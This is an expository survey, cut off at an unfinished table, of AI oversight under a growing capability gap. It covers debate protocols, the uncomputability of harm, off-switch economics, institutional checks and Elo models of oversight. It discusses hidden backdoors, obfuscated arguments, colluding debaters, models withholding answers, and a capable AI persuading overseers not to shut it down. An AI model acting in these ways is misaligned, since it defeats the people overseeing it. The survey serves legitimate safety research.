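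His fullest argument that this could work is *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), about OpenAI's plans. He points out that most football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and most people can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies have to judge their employees in far less time than the work takes. He also gives figures from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

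Chance could account for much of the 77% agreement. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong, since they will often miss the same errors.

Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a fair point, but reviewers of human work rely partly on the author's honesty, and few scientists plant errors in their own papers.

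A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting research proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Leike accepts that flaws planted on purpose may be much harder to find. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can put a hidden backdoor into a model, and an evaluator who has never heard of this will approve the code. If the code is too dangerous to run before the review is finished, he thinks rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw, in which case checking the code would no longer be easier than producing it.

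Checking an answer is also difficult when some consequences arrive late. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI that predicts human biology very well but can't explain its predictions. It designs a drug that shows no problems in human trials, but the trials can't detect side effects that take many years to appear. His general response, following Christiano, is that if a system can't give evidence for its answer, people should throw the answer out and do the task some other way. Leike accepts that this might be expensive, but he thinks even a large cost may be tolerable for alignment research, because the research doesn't have to compete in a market.

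Alignment research also has no agreed test of success. Leike wrote in 2022 that the best available measure of conceptual work was whether other researchers thought it was progress, and that they largely disagreed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite much of a year's work. He is still optimistic because researchers can measure success in several areas, for example by tracking how often an automated auditor gets a model to misbehave. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* likewise treats some parts of the research as easier to evaluate than others.

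For the rest, Leike suggests having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. A commenter on the 2026 post doubts that this would catch subtle mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors, whereas copies of one model, or a few closely related ones, tend to repeat the same errors.

### Is harm uncomputable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to show that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose such a procedure existed. Take any program T and build a new one that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T halts, so the procedure could also determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

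Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain such a machine in every case, and that people deciding whether a machine is harmful will at best have a small but nonzero error rate.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with the capability gap because it applies just as much to very simple programs. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentions an idealised computer with six working states that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops. The paper also acknowledges that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that their confidence is justified in practice, though it says this confidence probably would not carry over to superintelligence.

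*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that an overseer only needs to know about one particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, and developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued at length that AI is uncontrollable, agrees. In a comment on Leike's 2022 post, he quotes his own paper, which grants that we don't have to deal with an arbitrary AI "as if gifted to us by aliens". In effect, Christiano's "try again" also works for whole systems.

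Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this answer. They think programs restricted enough to verify could not help with problems like epidemics and poverty. That may be true of today's verification methods, but they don't prove it must stay true.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes what a checkable system might look like. One pass through a typical neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. An agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever, but developers can cap the number of rounds. They could then try every possible input to check whether the outputs are always acceptable, but even an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, has more than 10^300 possible values. A design that needs less computation runs a judging program on each output and replaces anything it rejects with a safe default.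 Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judging program, and people who can't tell a harmful output from a good one won't be able to write it.

### How the cost of checking grows

For some tasks, longer answers take more work to check, but the ability of whoever produced them makes no difference. Examples include factoring, the dormitory problem, and formal proofs that a small program can check step by step. Even an unbounded capability gap doesn't weaken oversight of these tasks, provided that people asked for the right thing.

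Large programs, research papers and complicated plans take more work to check as the producer becomes more capable, because a better producer can write more, make it more intricate and hide flaws more skilfully. If the capability gap is bounded, overseers may be able to manage the extra work. If it isn't, they will eventually fall behind unless their AI assistants improve as fast as the systems they are checking. Overseers can sometimes make checking easy again by requiring evidence with each answer, as with the product of two primes, but they then lose good answers that come without evidence.

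Some tasks also have no reliable check, such as predicting a drug's effects after twenty years or choosing a line of alignment research that will still work on much more capable systems. In his talk, Leike says he doesn't know whether we have a good way to tell which economic policies are good. People already have this trouble with one another's answers, even without a capability gap. They can sometimes wait and see what happens, but a regulator that waited twenty years for every result would approve few drugs.

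## What debate theory says a weak judge can decide

Debate addresses unreported flaws by adding a second AI system, as capable as the first, and rewarding it for finding a flaw in the first system's work. If it can't find one, that is some evidence that the work is sound.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems, which papers on debate usually call Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. Developers train both systems to win, and afterwards they can use the systems' answers without holding debates.

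In one example, a judge must decide where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped at Alice's objection, the judge would have wrongly chosen Alaska. The judge never had to compare beaches or prices, because each debater raised only the point that mattered most.

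Neither debater has to defend a wrong answer, and both may give the same answer. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, each debater does best by answering correctly. Irving and colleagues consider whether the claim holds for human judges an open empirical question, and experiments have since tested it. The theory concerns what a judge could decide if both debaters played perfectly.

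### Counting primes without counting them

To prove results about debate, theorists replace the human judge with a computer program with limited time. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in P. If one AI system supplies evidence, the judge can also confirm a "yes" to any question in NP, such as whether an acceptable selection of students exists for the dormitory. Debate also lets the judge confirm a "no", because an opponent who knows of an acceptable selection can show it.

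Irving and colleagues show that debates with more rounds can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They include who wins from a given position in a game of Go with a turn limit, and what state a simulated physical system will be in after an astronomical number of steps.

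Counting primes shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split her total into two parts, so she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob points to the second part. Alice splits it into 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob again points to the second part. They continue until Alice is defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins.

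For the primes up to a trillion, 40 rounds of halving are enough to reach a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and test whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no wrong count to challenge. But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, so he must be able to count the primes himself.

### Reading 43 bits of a trillion-step computation

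*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Its main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to one alleged error.

The computation is described as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If he names a gate, the judge looks up what Alice wrote for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that one step.

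If every gate's output follows from its inputs, the final answer is right, so a wrong answer means at least one gate is wrong. An honest Bob can therefore always name a bad gate when Alice has lied. If she hasn't lied, there is no bad gate for a dishonest Bob to name.

Naming one gate out of s takes log2(s) bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check it:

bits read ≤ log2(s) + 3

For a computation of 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion, the judge needs to read at most 40 + 3 = 43 bits. Making the computation a million times longer adds only about 20 bits. Alice still has to write down a trillion values for the original computation, so only the judge saves work.

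The main theorem comes from applying the same trick to the judge. In an ordinary debate, the judge may have to read a long transcript and reason about it at length. Alice can write out every step of that reasoning too, and Bob can point to a step that is wrong. It follows that O(log n) bits are enough for everything that efficient debate can decide, where n is the length of the question and O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. The theorem also says that debates in which the judge reads so little can decide nothing more than this. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advance help that depends only on the question's length.)

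According to the paper, a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to decide a million-bit question. That is the minimum for questions whose answer depends on every bit. If the judge's original reasoning took n³ gates for an n-bit question, the bound would still be only about 63 bits.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers well-defined yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular program prints 1 when given a particular input. Nobody has stated "Is this plan safe?" that precisely, and questions that are precise enough may not require a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 1992 result that a single untrusted system with unlimited computing power can prove to a weak judge its answer to any PSPACE question. That method fails when some steps depend on human judgment, and a second debater helps in those cases.

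An honest debater must also be able to find the error. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always redo Alice's work.

The two sides must not collude, either. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and the debaters might learn to tell lies that agree. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that debaters can all lie even without an agreement. In its model, the debaters know the truth and answer in turn, and each mainly wants the judge to pick its answer. If they all give the same answer, the judge has to accept it and no debate takes place. Two debaters who slightly prefer the judge to be wrong will still both answer correctly, provided the truth is a little easier to argue for. With a third debater, all three answer wrongly. The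 model lets debaters on the same side share a win, unlike ordinary two-sided debate, but it shows that adding debaters can lead the judge to a wrong answer.

The judge must also get the checked step right. Dishonest debaters will steer towards steps that people tend to misjudge, so a rare kind of mistake could decide many debates. If three judges each make independent errors 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but voting doesn't help when all three share the same prejudice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error among the open problems for debate.

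### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, which matters in debate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. It calls these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the RSA factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know she is wrong, but to identify which range contains a factor, and then which part of that range, her opponent Bob would have to factor the number, which nobody has managed to do. He can say only that there must be an error somewhere, which a dishonest debater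 can also say about a sound proof.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They had more trouble with physics questions, including one about icebergs. A dishonest debater can pick a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argue as if the claim were true, and repeat this many times. The dishonest debater ends up relying on several false claims, but neither debater knows which ones are false.

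If one step in 1,000 is false and Bob picks a step at random, he will find the error in about one debate in 1,000. A sound argument of 1,000 steps looks almost the same to the judge, since every step that anyone checks is fine and one debater says there is an error somewhere. A judge who rejected all such arguments would reject sound ones too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to check with their own computing power, or if it would be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong.

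*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater with limited computing time can still win. However, the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, they would have to document why every part of the code works.

### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits that claim. She scores points if Bob's later estimates, or a human judge's answer in the last round, show that he was wrong in the direction she said, and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction.

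Suppose Alice makes 100 smaller claims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 99% likely to be true. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains very little from her lie. Bob no longer needs to find the false claim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always find good enough estimates with not much more computing power than Alice uses.

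However, a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all 100 claims are true, and Alice could show only that each estimate was one point too low. The protocol would then reject a sound argument. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, which is one whose conclusion doesn't depend too precisely on the probabilities of the smaller claims. Stability has a number, ρ. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, then

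P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

An argument that needs all of its 100 claims to be true has a ρ of 100. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and a majority is enough to settle the question, ρ is about 4.

Alice needs stability to win when she is right, but Bob doesn't need it to stop her when she is wrong. The protocol is therefore safe for unstable arguments but of little use for them. Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, since one bad step ruins them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to software that checks proofs. (In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem, which had come from an earlier definition of stability.)

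Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She wanted a way to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both when they are unstable. It also guarantees correct answers only on average across many questions, and only if training leads the debaters to play well.

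Training might not do that. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that developers would need evidence that a model wasn't holding back answers that would earn it more reward. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game. The smallest model's prover barely changed its behaviour, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. These models are tiny by current standards, and Guan and Hou don't think their result refutes the theory.

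### Human judgment as a black box

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any simple question without revealing how it reached its answer. This lets the theory cover vague questions, such as whether a study is sound, without anyone writing down rules for answering them. But the oracle's answer counts as the truth by definition, so the model leaves out human error.

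Their protocol uses random checks. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 papers on it support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and has at least about a 26% chance of catching her. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single false one could change the result, and his chance might be as low as 2%. The rules let Bob object that an argument like the one from 50 papers is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

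If each paper's soundness depends on further claims, Bob has to pick a false claim at every level. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, his chance of doing so is at least 1 in 64 (4³), so about 300 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability. Checking everything could mean checking almost a million claims (99³). Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, for every question and not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on the same argument.

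### The gap between the debaters

In all these results, the gap in capability between the judge and the debaters can in theory be unlimited, because a judge can check one gate without knowing what the circuit is for.

The capability gap between the debaters usually can't be large. Irving and colleagues note that a novice can learn whether a Go position is winning by watching two strong players finish the game and counting the score. But if one player is much stronger than the other, that player may win from a losing position, so the novice learns little about the position from the score. Similarly, if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she could win a debate with a false argument he can't refute. In the comments on the prover–estimator post, Irving says that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, because Bob has to know what Alice knows.

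Developers can keep the debaters equal by using two copies of the same model, however capable it becomes. The copies will have the same blind spots, though, and might collude more easily. In most debates, neither a person nor an older, trusted AI system could replace Bob against a far more capable Alice.

Robust arguments are an exception. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to choose what to check, and he doesn't have to work out which claims are false. Chen and colleagues' methods don't need Bob when a conclusion would still hold if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong, and some of them work even against a system with unlimited computing power. The methods require someone to specify the whole computation in advance, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation that uses an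 oracle. A much weaker opponent can catch a lie that has to appear in many places, but may miss one that depends on a single hidden error.

Even perfectly matched debaters need an argument whose steps a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even though they couldn't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check. Their confidence comes partly from concepts and intuitions built up over many cases. If more capable AI systems rely on concepts further and further from ours, debate may let the judge check a shrinking share of what they know.

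## Which oversight powers depend on understanding the system

Some oversight powers require people to understand an AI system or keep up with it, while others require little more than a physical or legal means of intervening. For example, people who can't judge a system's work may still be able to cut off its electricity.

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists five properties of "meaningful human control". People must comprehend what the system is doing and be able to change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. They also have powers that don't require acting on the system itself, such as withholding the computers it runs on, refusing to deploy it, and making its developer pay for any harm.

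Suppose a bank uses an AI to make payments. An employee can override a bad payment only if they recognise that it is bad and act before the money is gone. A limit of $10,000 per payment works however fast the AI makes payments, but the engineers who set it have to foresee that large payments are the danger, and the AI could still make 200 payments of $9,000. The bank could also have refused to buy the AI, which wouldn't have required anyone to understand individual payments.

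Here is how the eight powers compare:

| Power | Must the overseer understand the system? | Must the overseer keep up with it? | Lever required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Yes, by definition | Only if it acts without waiting | Access to its records and internal workings |
| Goal modification | Little to retrain it, a lot to confirm that the new goal took hold | No, if people can pause it | Access to the model and its training |
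| Behavioural boundaries | Enough to foresee which actions are dangerous | No, once software enforces the limit | Control of its permissions and connections |
| Decision override | Yes, for the decision in question | Yes, unless it has to wait for approval | Authority to block or reverse the decision |
| Emergency shutdown | Not to do it, but often to know when | Yes, if harm comes quickly | A switch it can't disable, and no copies elsewhere |
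| Withholding computing power | Very little | No | Control of chips, data centres or electricity |
| Refusing deployment | Very little, since suspicion is enough | No | Authority over its release or purchase |
| Legal liability | Enough to trace the harm to it | No, since courts act afterwards | Courts, and a developer able to pay |

People can have some of these powers without the others. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, lists legibility, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles.

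The oversight powers that require the least understanding of an AI system are also the least selective. Withholding computing power stops an AI's good work along with its bad work. Liability is more selective, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and a developer could not pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre thinks people could not have meaningful control over a superintelligence, at least on the current path. He first argues that control is adversarial. It sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they will lose no matter what restrictions they impose at the start.

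Aguirre's second argument applies even to an AI that wants what we want. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, he points out that parents try hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about nearly everything and still do as she says. Alignment and control are therefore different. Aguirre compares humans controlling a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors", and expects that the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would rule out control however friendly the AI was.

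*Control Inversion* shows what speed alone would do by imagining a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her company. When she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for her staff, or ten working weeks. A decision that takes her ten minutes holds them up for more than a working day. Clark, an Anthropic employee who found the analogy quite persuasive, explains in the newsletter *Import AI 435* that the staff mean well but can't run a company this way, so they find bureaucratic ways around her. For example, they might ask her to approve general policies and then set up a committee to interpret them while she is asleep.

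Aguirre's third argument is that the conditions in which companies build AI make strong controls harder to put in place and maintain. Companies are racing each other, they save money by delegating more, and AI systems may spread on their own.

The first argument is much weaker if the AI doesn't resist. The second partly depends on a choice, because the staff could wait for their chief executive. Aguirre says in the interview that a system that must keep coming back for approval runs at human speed. People can therefore keep up with an AI by slowing it down, although this won't help them understand a plan that is too complex for them. But a company whose AI waits for people will struggle against a competitor whose AI doesn't, so the third argument seems to me the strongest.

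He concedes that developers might build a controllable superintelligence by formally verifying it and expanding its abilities gradually, but says they would have to reverse almost all of their current priorities.

### A switch that works but nobody uses

An obvious reply to Aguirre is that a computer without electricity doesn't run, however clever its software is. This is true as long as the system has no copies elsewhere. But people also have to decide when to use the switch, and shutting a system down is worth it only if

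p × H > C

where p is the chance that leaving it on will cause a disaster, H is the cost of that disaster, and C is the cost of shutting the system down.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and shutting the system down for a day costs $1 million. The overseer should shut it down on any day when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000. If warning signs raise the overseer's estimate to 1 in 10 on a bad day, the off switch is very valuable. But if good and bad days look the same, the estimate never changes. An overseer whose estimate stays at 1 in 5,000 will leave the system on every day, with about an even chance of a disaster within ten years, while one whose estimate stays at 1 in 500 will leave it off every day. In both cases, the off switch adds nothing to the original decision about whether to deploy.

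People who can't evaluate a system's behaviour can still refuse to deploy it, or refuse to let anyone build systems of that kind. These are choices about the system as a whole, and they require some judgment about how dangerous such systems tend to be. People might base that judgment on weaker systems or on theory.

A capable system could also talk the overseer out of using the switch, which lowers the overseer's estimate of p without making the system safer. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no real adult allies. He may have the legal right to dismiss anyone, but he needs adults to tell him whom to dismiss. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination could make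 formal checks "practically irrelevant".

One precaution is to keep whoever controls the switch from reading anything the system writes. That person would be hard to persuade, but would also miss any honest explanation of why an alarming plan was safe.

Dependence instead raises C. AI Impacts also quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct human control gets harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. If a shutdown cost $500 million instead of $1 million, the overseer in the example should wait until a disaster was more likely than not. A hospital can keep this cost down by employing people who can work without the AI and having them practise, but that is expensive, and a competitive hospital will be tempted to cut it.

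With a bounded gap, people may still be able to recognise some warning signs and do some of the work themselves. If the gap keeps growing, the off switch may keep working while people have less and less reason to trust their decisions about using it.

### When separate checks fail together

Governments already oversee bodies that know more than they do. Central bankers understand monetary policy far better than most legislators, but legislators can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bankers in public, and replace the bank's leaders through the appointments process. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether such oversight would survive if the expert body were a superintelligence.

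Rost calls a gap "bounded" if overseers can still evaluate the body for themselves, and "radical" if they can't evaluate it well enough for the usual checks to work. A gap could stop growing and still be radical in this sense.

The imagined superintelligence has a limited job, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, which also lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do the job, so the remaining problems don't come from a hostile AI.

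Rost then asks whether the arrangement meets six conditions, and tests each condition first on an existing institution:

- **Legitimacy** requires an acceptable basis for the body's authority, which on one influential view means reasons that citizens can assess. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a secret algorithm that predicts reoffending, but only with warnings about its limits and only as advice.
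- **Accountability** requires openness, an obligation to answer questions, and penalties for failure. Central banks largely meet this condition.
- **Corrigibility** means that people can correct the body or shut it down. Roman dictators had six-month terms, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but later emergency powers have tended to expand.
- **Non-domination** requires that people can effectively contest what the body does. Courts, member states and a parliament can all challenge the European Commission, though critics think this is not enough.
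- **Subsidiarity** means leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on these grounds. The Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of political support.
- **Resilience** means that the rest of government can carry on if the body fails. Financial regulators did badly on this in 2008.

Rost finds that four of the six would fail structurally under a superintelligence, meaning they would fail however people implemented the arrangement. Better institutions might fix the other two. Several AI systems could check one another, so that government didn't depend on a single one (resilience), and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's job (subsidiarity). Those limits would be under constant pressure, because legislatures would keep giving the AI more work that it did better, and people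 would forgive it for overstepping in a crisis.

Rost treats the problems with accountability and corrigibility as dependent on the state of the technology, so research might solve them. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to fix, and Rost thinks they require new political theory. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, so disclosure would have solved the problem. But a superintelligence might reason in ways no person could follow even with full access. It is also unclear what contesting its decisions would mean if it outperformed everyone who might contest them.

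For oversight, the most important point in the analysis is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken together when people can no longer evaluate the body independently, because all three rely on that ability. Otherwise, one check can make up for the weakness of another. For example, a central bank can be secretive but still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. If each of three independent checks misses a serious failure 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they instead rely on the same judgment and fail together, all three miss it 20% of the time.

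Rost considers the objection that the result is circular, since a ruler whom nobody can understand was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions. This shows that not everything fails them, but the conclusion about legitimacy still follows closely from how Rost defines the case. Rost accepts that the failure of legitimacy would become an ordinary technical problem if a superintelligence could explain its decisions well enough for people to assess them. The point about checks failing together is less vulnerable to the objection, because it applies to any system whose overseers are losing the ability to evaluate it.

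### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even if an AI made better decisions than people, human judgment would still matter, because superior knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know much better than a patient which operation would be best, but normally still needs the patient's consent.

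This reply matters more as AI improves. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly on the grounds that no group of people has the knowledge or virtue for it. Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, so the case against guardianship would need grounds other than the guardians' ignorance.

Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is more favourable to AI. On this view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Someone who wants to recover from an infection has reason to take the right dose, and will do better by following a pharmacist than by guessing. They don't have to understand the pharmacology, but they must be able to judge the pharmacist's record. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but a radical gap threatens it. The AI's actions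 may have such large effects that nobody can tell what would have happened without them, and the AI could influence the measures people use to judge it.

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to an AI with a perfect record. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it, so people ruled by a kind master are still not free. An aligned superintelligence that nobody could overrule would be such a master, just as the loving parents in Aguirre's example are still in charge of their children.

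These arguments are about who should decide, and they don't give anyone the means to enforce the decision. They do show that human judgment doesn't become irrelevant just because the AI would choose better.

An AI also has to learn from people what they want. In the podcast, Aguirre imagines telling a very fast system to invent a fusion reactor. The system may be far better than any engineer at designing one, but it still has to find out whether its owner wants 10 gigawatts or 100. He expects it would often decide for itself, because waiting for an answer would take so long. For close control, he wants people to be able to redirect a system when it goes wrong, and the system to learn from the correction.

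A growing gap doesn't remove this source of evidence, since a patient doesn't need to know more medicine than the AI to have a preference between a longer life and a less painful one. However, a very capable system might predict the patient's answer better than the patient could, or influence the answer by how it asked the question. People also disagree, and Aguirre notes impossibility results about combining several people's preferences in a way they would all accept as fair.

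### The public dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about who should decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. By her account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason that if AI has proved better than people at jobs like curing diseases and preventing disasters, insisting on human control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

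Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks. Amodei had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball told Mills that expecting a handover is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though only some welcome it. Elon Musk repeated his view that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors". He has backed technology to connect human brains with computers so people keep some advantage.

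Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and described his view of automating tasks as "mixed". He thought limits might be necessary on AI that builds the next AI systems too autonomously.

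Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks.

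The stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Castro reports that Altman, too, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and all of these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable but hard to apply to public tasks. An AI that assigns hospital beds across a country is completing a task and also deciding who gets treated first. A legislature could hand an AI control of the beds, then the ambulances, then the health budget, with good evidence each time that the AI would do better. At each step, fewer people would know how to do the work, and taking it back would be harder.

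## Models of oversight success as the gap grows

People who can't judge a far more capable AI system might rely on AI systems of intermediate capability to oversee it. Whether this works depends on how often each overseer fails and how many overseers it takes to cross the gap. Engels and colleagues modeled this mathematically, giving AI systems separate Elo ratings as overseers and as systems under oversight.

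### How ability turns into skill at oversight

A more capable system isn't always better at a particular task. Engels and colleagues model skill at a task as a line that rises with general ability but is flat at both ends. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a player can't do the task at all, and a little more ability doesn't help. Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises steadily. Above g₂, more ability no longer improves skill.

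- If g ≤ g₁, task rating = floor
- If g₁ < g < g₂, task rating = floor + m × (g − g₁)
- If g ≥ g₂, task rating = ceiling

The slope m is the number of points a player gains on the task for each point of general ability. With a slope of 0.5, for example, 400 more points of general ability add 200 points on the task.

Engels and colleagues first tested these curves on the game of counting to 21, for which the models wrote programs that played each other. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Game ratings levelled off at the top once the models had found the winning strategy. They also levelled off at the bottom, although some of the weaker models were far from the curve. The researchers suspect that Arena ratings partly measure what people like rather than ability.

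The overseer and the system have separate curves, so the outcome at large gaps depends heavily on where each curve levels off. Suppose that skill at evading oversight stops rising 400 points above the best rating an overseer can reach. The overseer will then win 1 game in 11 against any system at that ceiling, however capable. If evasion stops 400 points below the overseer's best instead, the overseer will win 10 games in 11. In both cases, the gap in general ability can grow without limit while the gap on the oversight task stays bounded.

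### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games that resemble real oversight more closely.

| Game | Who must detect what | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
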